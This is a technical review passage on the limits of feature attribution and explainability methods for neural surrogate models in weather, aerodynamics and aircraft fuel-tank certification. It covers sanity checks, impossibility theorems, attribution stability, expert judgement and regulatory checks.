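With integrated gradients and input times gradient, the signs of the contributions became random almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had scrambled several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply by the input, so its shape remains in the map. Suppose the baseline is average pressure, and the pressure is 30 hectopascals below average inside a cyclone and average everywhere else. A network with random gradients of about ±1 then produces contributions of about ±30 inside the cyclone and zero outside. On a map of absolute values, this useless network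 would seem to rely on the cyclone.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the test also depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A user should therefore run the test on the surrogate and data in question instead of relying on published results for image classifiers. A pass rules out only the worst case, an explanation that does not depend on the network's training.

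In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparently significant brain activity. Their method of analysis, which was common at the time, did not correct for the large number of statistical tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems. To demonstrate this, the paper analyses a language model with random weights and finds internal values that correlate with whether a film review is positive. Some such correlations are expected by chance, since about 50 of every 1,000 unrelated values will pass the usual 5% significance test.

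Statistical corrections remove these flukes but don't solve a harder problem. Even a network with random weights passes on information about its input, so a simple classifier trained on its internal values can often recover something real about the input that the network never learned. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only the difference between the two results as a finding. MacMillan and Ouellette made this comparison for GraphCast.

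Comparing a trained network with a randomised copy can't show which of several explanations of the trained network is right. Networks often have more than one internal route to the same output, and when a researcher disables one, another may take over. So a weather model may have been using a feature even if removing it leaves the forecast unchanged.

### What a contribution cannot establish

Integrated gradients and SHAP can mislead even when they pass every randomisation test. A user who sees a positive contribution may conclude that raising the input would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a conclusion can be no better than a guess.

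A symmetric wing, for example, has no lift at an angle of attack of zero. As its nose tilts up, the lift grows until the wing stalls, and then the lift falls. Suppose the lift coefficient is 1.5 at 15 degrees and 1.2 at 18 degrees. With zero degrees as the baseline, the angle's contribution at 18 degrees is +1.2, even though increasing the angle further would reduce the lift.

Now suppose a surrogate misses the stall and predicts that lift rises in a straight line to 1.2 at 18 degrees. Integrated gradients again gives the angle a contribution of +1.2, which matches the solver's exactly. Yet if the angle increased further, the surrogate's lift would rise when it should fall.

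The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Complete means that the contributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own function.

The input must also vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user cares about. The model family must be rich enough to combine any response within that range with various piecewise-linear shapes outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet this condition.

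Suppose a user wants to decide from an attribution whether the output rises or falls with an input. Under these conditions, any rule for deciding satisfies

guaranteed detection rate ≤ worst-case false alarm rate

which a coin toss also achieves. Both rates refer to the least favourable model in the family, so the theorem does not show that attributions are uninformative for a particular surrogate. A user would need further knowledge of that surrogate to rely on them.

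Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on eight standard datasets. They varied one input by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attribution matched the direction of the response. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing. Plain gradients and other local methods did better on some simple tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

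The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient when the changes to the input are small enough. At 18 degrees, the gradient of lift is negative in the solver and positive in the surrogate, so comparing the two would reveal the missing stall. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with altered inputs. This is easy with a surrogate, since 20 runs of the aerofoil surrogate take little more than a minute. But these runs show only how the surrogate responds, and the user still needs a solver or an experiment to judge whether the response is right.

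A simpler model used to explain a network can match the network's predictions closely and still leave out what makes them accurate. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted a linear model to the predictions of a network that estimates medical insurance costs. The linear model reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but explained only 67% of the variance in the actual costs. The network explained 87%, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs explained 78%.

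### Maps that move when the forecast does not

In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) tested the stability of attributions in a regional weather model for France that forecasts one hour ahead on a grid of about 2.5 kilometres. For 100 heavy-rain events over Paris, they mapped how the predicted rain depended on the west–east wind at the height of the jet stream. They then added random noise to that wind and recomputed the maps.

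Noise of up to 40% of the wind field's range raised the forecast error by less than 1%, but it moved the centre of the attribution map by an average of 10 to 15 kilometres, or four to six grid cells. When the model used its own predictions to forecast five hours ahead, the map's brightest point moved by as much as 115 kilometres, while the forecast error rose by less than 1.5%.

Noise of that size is not small, but it affected only one of the model's 21 input fields, which may be why the forecasts hardly got worse. It also varied independently from one grid point to the next, unlike real wind, so the altered inputs were off-manifold. Forecast error is an indirect measure of whether the forecast changed, since two different forecasts can have the same error.

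Essafouri and colleagues regard the displacement as a failure of the attribution method. They suggest that noise changes the paths that gradients take through the network, for example through layers that keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood. To correct this, they make 20 maps from noisy inputs and combine them by averaging the positions of bright spots. For two maps with bright spots at 0 and 20 kilometres, ordinary averaging gives two faint spots, while their method gives one spot at 10 kilometres. The combined maps were more stable but took about twice as long to compute as an ordinary average.

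However, an explanation that changes abruptly may be correct. For example, a surrogate might exactly reproduce one Euler step of 0.01 for the Lorenz equations, starting with x and y both at 5. If z is 27, the surrogate predicts a y of 5.00, and the sensitivity of that prediction to x is +0.01. If z is 29, it predicts 4.90, and the sensitivity is −0.01. The prediction changes by only 2%, but the sensitivity correctly reverses its sign. Over longer forecasts, a chaotic system amplifies such differences, so an explanation that stayed the same could be wrong.

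A user could distinguish the two cases by adding the same disturbance to the solver's input and checking whether the adjoint model's sensitivities move in the same way. Essafouri and colleagues evaluated their maps without a physical reference, so their results do not show how much of the movement was error. Chaos seems unlikely to explain all the movement in a forecast of only one hour.

Retraining a surrogate can also change its explanations. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, with no ties, which differs from its meaning in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. If two inputs are interchangeable in the training data, some training runs will produce a model that relies more on the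 first, and others will produce one that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking has to differ between these models, so it cannot be stable. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

They recommend averaging the attributions over an ensemble and reporting a tie where the average shows no clear difference. The number of models needed is about

M = 2.71 σ² / Δ²

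where Δ is the average gap between the two inputs' attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. If σ is twice Δ, 11 models are enough to get the order right about 95% of the time.

Averaging attributions across models resolves their disagreement by explaining the ensemble rather than any individual model. For the three climate emulators that gave sea temperature weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the averaged attributions are equal for temperature and carbon dioxide. But the emulator with a weight of 0.1 relies almost entirely on carbon dioxide, and a user who runs only that emulator would not learn this from the average.

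### Experts and plausible explanations

Researchers often treat agreement with expert opinion as a sign that an explanation is good. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025), for instance, says its explanations make predictions more trustworthy because they match what experts perceive. Agreement with experts measures how plausible an explanation is, but a forecast with a plausible explanation can still be wrong.

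In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) worked with Korea's meteorological research institute on a network that predicts rain up to six hours ahead from radar images. They first tested explanation methods for faithfulness and chose integrated gradients because removing the inputs it highlighted worsened the forecasts fastest. Experts then examined its maps for cases of extreme rain with recognisable weather patterns. One map highlighted a mountain range where moist air from two seas converged, which fits how meteorologists explain such storms.

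The explanations made users trust the system more and find it more useful, and users preferred intuitive explanations to those from attribution algorithms. However, users can trust a system more without catching more of its wrong forecasts. The project also addressed errors more directly by correcting the network's confidence estimates. For forecasts six hours ahead, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 32 percentage points to 0.3.

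Evidence from other fields suggests that explanations help people little beyond the AI advice they accompany. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People with AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people who received the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits. Haag found no significant difference between attributions, similar examples and descriptions of what would have changed the answer.

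Explanations work as a safeguard only if they help people reject wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations improved people's overall use of AI advice by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The difference is not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ranges from a fall to about 32% to a rise to about 44%. The overall improvement must therefore have come from people following correct advice more often, an effect that would make a surrogate more useful but not safer.

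*Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) discusses the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice. This could easily happen with a surrogate. Suppose that every extra gram of water vapour per kilogram of air upwind adds 5 millimetres of rain in a valley, but a surrogate has learned 10. With 4 extra grams, it adds 40 millimetres of rain instead of 20. If software scales each attribution map to its own maximum, the surrogate's map looks the same as the correct one. A meteorologist would see that the model has found the right cause and would have no reason to doubt the amount. Showing the contributions in millimetres next to a physical reference would reveal the error.

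A correct prediction can also have an odd explanation. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, a monsoon front, the explanation map was brightest along the edge of the radar's range. That edge has no meteorological significance, and they considered the pattern an artefact. But they also noted that the storm was probably moving in from outside that range. A network that receives only radar images can first detect such a storm at the edge, so relying on the edge may be sensible. An expert who rejected every forecast with a map like this could discard good ones.

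Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues point out in *Imperfections of XAI* that incorrect explanations have also been studied less than incorrect advice. A useful experiment for surrogates would have experts judge a mix of predictions that a solver has shown to be right or wrong, with only half the experts seeing the explanations. The researchers would then count the wrong predictions each group caught and the right ones it rejected. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Meanwhile, an expert can reduce the influence of hindsight by writing down the expected location, sign and size of the main contributions before looking at the map.

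### When known physics is incomplete

Even an expert with a perfectly faithful explanation can compare it only with known physics. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that neural networks can find relationships that classical theory has missed. They describe a turbulence study in which researchers used SHAP to identify the most important structures in a flow, then trained a controller to act on them. This worked better than training the controller to reduce drag directly. A check that rejected every unfamiliar dependence could discard such findings.

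How serious the risk is depends on which physics a prediction contradicts. A prediction that breaks a closed mass budget is almost certainly wrong. Turbulence models, simplified adjoints and accepted accounts of climate patterns are much less secure. In the aerofoil study, the residual was an incomplete check that penalised correct flows by rating a uniform wind above them, although the correct flows were not surprising. There appears to be no documented case of a check rejecting a real discovery by a surrogate.

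How to resolve a disagreement between a surrogate and a solver also depends on the origin of the training data. If a surrogate trained on simulations disagrees with its solver, it has failed to imitate the solver. Its prediction may still point to a consequence of the equations that no one had noticed, and a new solver run can confirm that. A surrogate trained on observations, such as GraphDOP, could in principle learn something that both the solver and the check lack. Running the solver cannot settle such a disagreement, so the user needs new measurements or a more detailed simulation.

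A practical compromise is to withhold predictions that contradict an accepted mechanism but keep a record of them. Suppose 51 predictions out of 10,000 do so, and 50 of these are wrong. Rejecting all 51 is correct for 98% of them. If later measurements support the remaining one, researchers can use the record to look for similar cases and correct the check.

### Surrogates trained or selected to pass

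A check is informative because a bad surrogate can fail it. Once developers train a surrogate to pass the check, or keep only the surrogates that pass, passing becomes weaker evidence. For example, training gave some of the crack-tip networks faithful, physical-looking heatmaps without making them reliable on unfamiliar data.

Selection can have this effect without any change to the training. Suppose a developer trains 100 surrogates and keeps the one whose explanations are closest to the physical reference. Each surrogate's score is the sum of its real quality and a random measurement error, and the two vary equally. Measured in standard deviations of real quality, the winner's score will be about 3.5 above average, but its real quality will be only about 1.8 above. Scoring the winner again on new cases with independent measurement errors removes the exaggeration, but it does not reveal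 faults that the score doesn't measure.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows how a measure of faithfulness can fail once explanations are optimised for it. The insertion score tests an explanation of an image classifier by restoring the pixels of a blanked-out image, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important. If the explanation is good, the classifier should quickly return to its original answer. Zhang and McMillan optimised explanations directly for this score, and these explanations achieved the highest scores.

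Disabling the internal channels that had supported the original answer left about 80% of the insertion score intact on convolutional networks, so the highlighted pixels were mostly bringing back the answer by a different internal route. The insertion score could not detect this, but a test that the optimisation had not targeted did. The experiment changed the explanations and not the classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about surrogates trained to pass physical checks. It still supports keeping some checks out of development, for example by giving an independent assessor solver runs that the developers never see.

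People can also manipulate explanations deliberately to make a faulty model look sound.

### Certification

Regulators have to decide whether a model is acceptable before anyone depends on it. Vinuesa and colleagues propose that regulators examine a model's explanations as well as its accuracy, and compare this to inspecting a structure. Under their framework, explanations should agree with conservation laws and other physical knowledge. Developers should also test whether the explanations remain stable for unfamiliar and extreme inputs, and treat inconsistent attributions as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The resulting records would help investigators trace a failure and decide who is liable.

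The proposal has been argued for but not tested, and Vinuesa and colleagues warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding. The demand for physical agreement is the easiest to justify, at least where a physical reference exists. The other two demands are harder to use. The French weather maps changed a lot while the forecasts stayed about as accurate, and correlated inputs can make attributions inconsistent across models that all predict well. A regulator who treated every such difference as a warning would reject many good predictions.

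The certification of aircraft fuel tanks is an example of what a regulator asks for. Many aircraft pump nitrogen-enriched air into their tanks to keep the oxygen level too low for an explosion. *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, by Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues, describes the analysis used to certify such a system under US regulation 25.981(b). The manufacturer simulates more than 10,000 flights with randomly varied conditions and calculates the fraction of time that tanks across the fleet are flammable.

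The team, from Ghent University and Boeing, developed surrogates using 12,000 simulated flights, a quarter of which were kept for testing. The surrogates predict ten temperatures and nine oxygen levels for every minute of a flight. A minute counts as flammable if at least one temperature is in the dangerous range and at least one oxygen level is above the limit. An earlier surrogate was more than 10,000 times as fast as the simulation.

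| Surrogate | Flammable minutes found | Flammable predictions that were correct | Accuracy over all minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier general model | 93.7% | 94.0% | 99.918% |
| New model for 19 outputs | 98.4% | 95.9% | 99.961% |
| Ensemble of new models | 98.6% | 97.5% | 99.973% |

High accuracy is misleading here because flammable minutes are rare. Together, the figures imply that only about 0.7% of minutes were flammable, so a model that never predicted a flammable minute would be 99.3% accurate. The total exposure, which the certification analysis needs, can also mislead. The earlier model is the least accurate surrogate but gives the closest total, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel. It underestimates the number of flammable minutes by only 0.3%, which is an error on the unsafe side, while the ensemble overestimates the number by about 1%.

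Heidari and colleagues consider rigorous uncertainty estimates and conservative predictions essential for approval. When they trained an ensemble without maintenance flights, which start with unusual oxygen levels, its networks' predictions differed clearly more on those flights. A few networks were enough for accurate predictions, but the coverage of the ensemble's ranges kept improving until it had about 23. The ensembles gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates of the three methods tested but were occasionally overconfident. The team left explanations and calibration to future work.

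They relate their work to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2023 roadmap and concept paper on machine learning. Such guidance has to fit the existing assurance system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how machine learning developers' practice of repeatedly retraining on new data conflicts with aviation standards, which call for documented requirements and fixed phases of development. It also cites a review that found that no single method, including formal verification and monitoring during use, is sufficient at every level of criticality.

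The table compares the main demands with what the available checks can provide for a surrogate like the one for fuel tanks.

| Demand | How far the checks can meet it |
|---|---|
| Accurate exposure across the fleet | Well, by comparison with simulated flights that were not used in training |
| Conservative predictions | Well, by widening the limits that count as flammable, at the price of more false alarms |
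| Reliable uncertainty estimates | Partly; ensembles respond to some unusual flights but can share an error |
| Explanations that agree with physics | Partly, where engineers can compute a physical reference |
| Stable explanations | Engineers can measure stability, but a change may be physically correct |
| Inconsistent attributions as a sign of uncertainty | Poorly, because correlated inputs also cause inconsistency |

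The checks best meet the demands that do not involve explanations. An engineer can also test the surrogate's results by choosing 300 flights at random from a planned analysis of 10,000 and running the full simulation on each. If none of the 300 has an unacceptable error, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the flights do. This takes 3% of the computation needed to simulate all 10,000, and the 1% bound holds even if the surrogate relies on a shortcut. The bound applies only to the set of flights the engineer sampled from, so a new route network or tank design needs a new sample.
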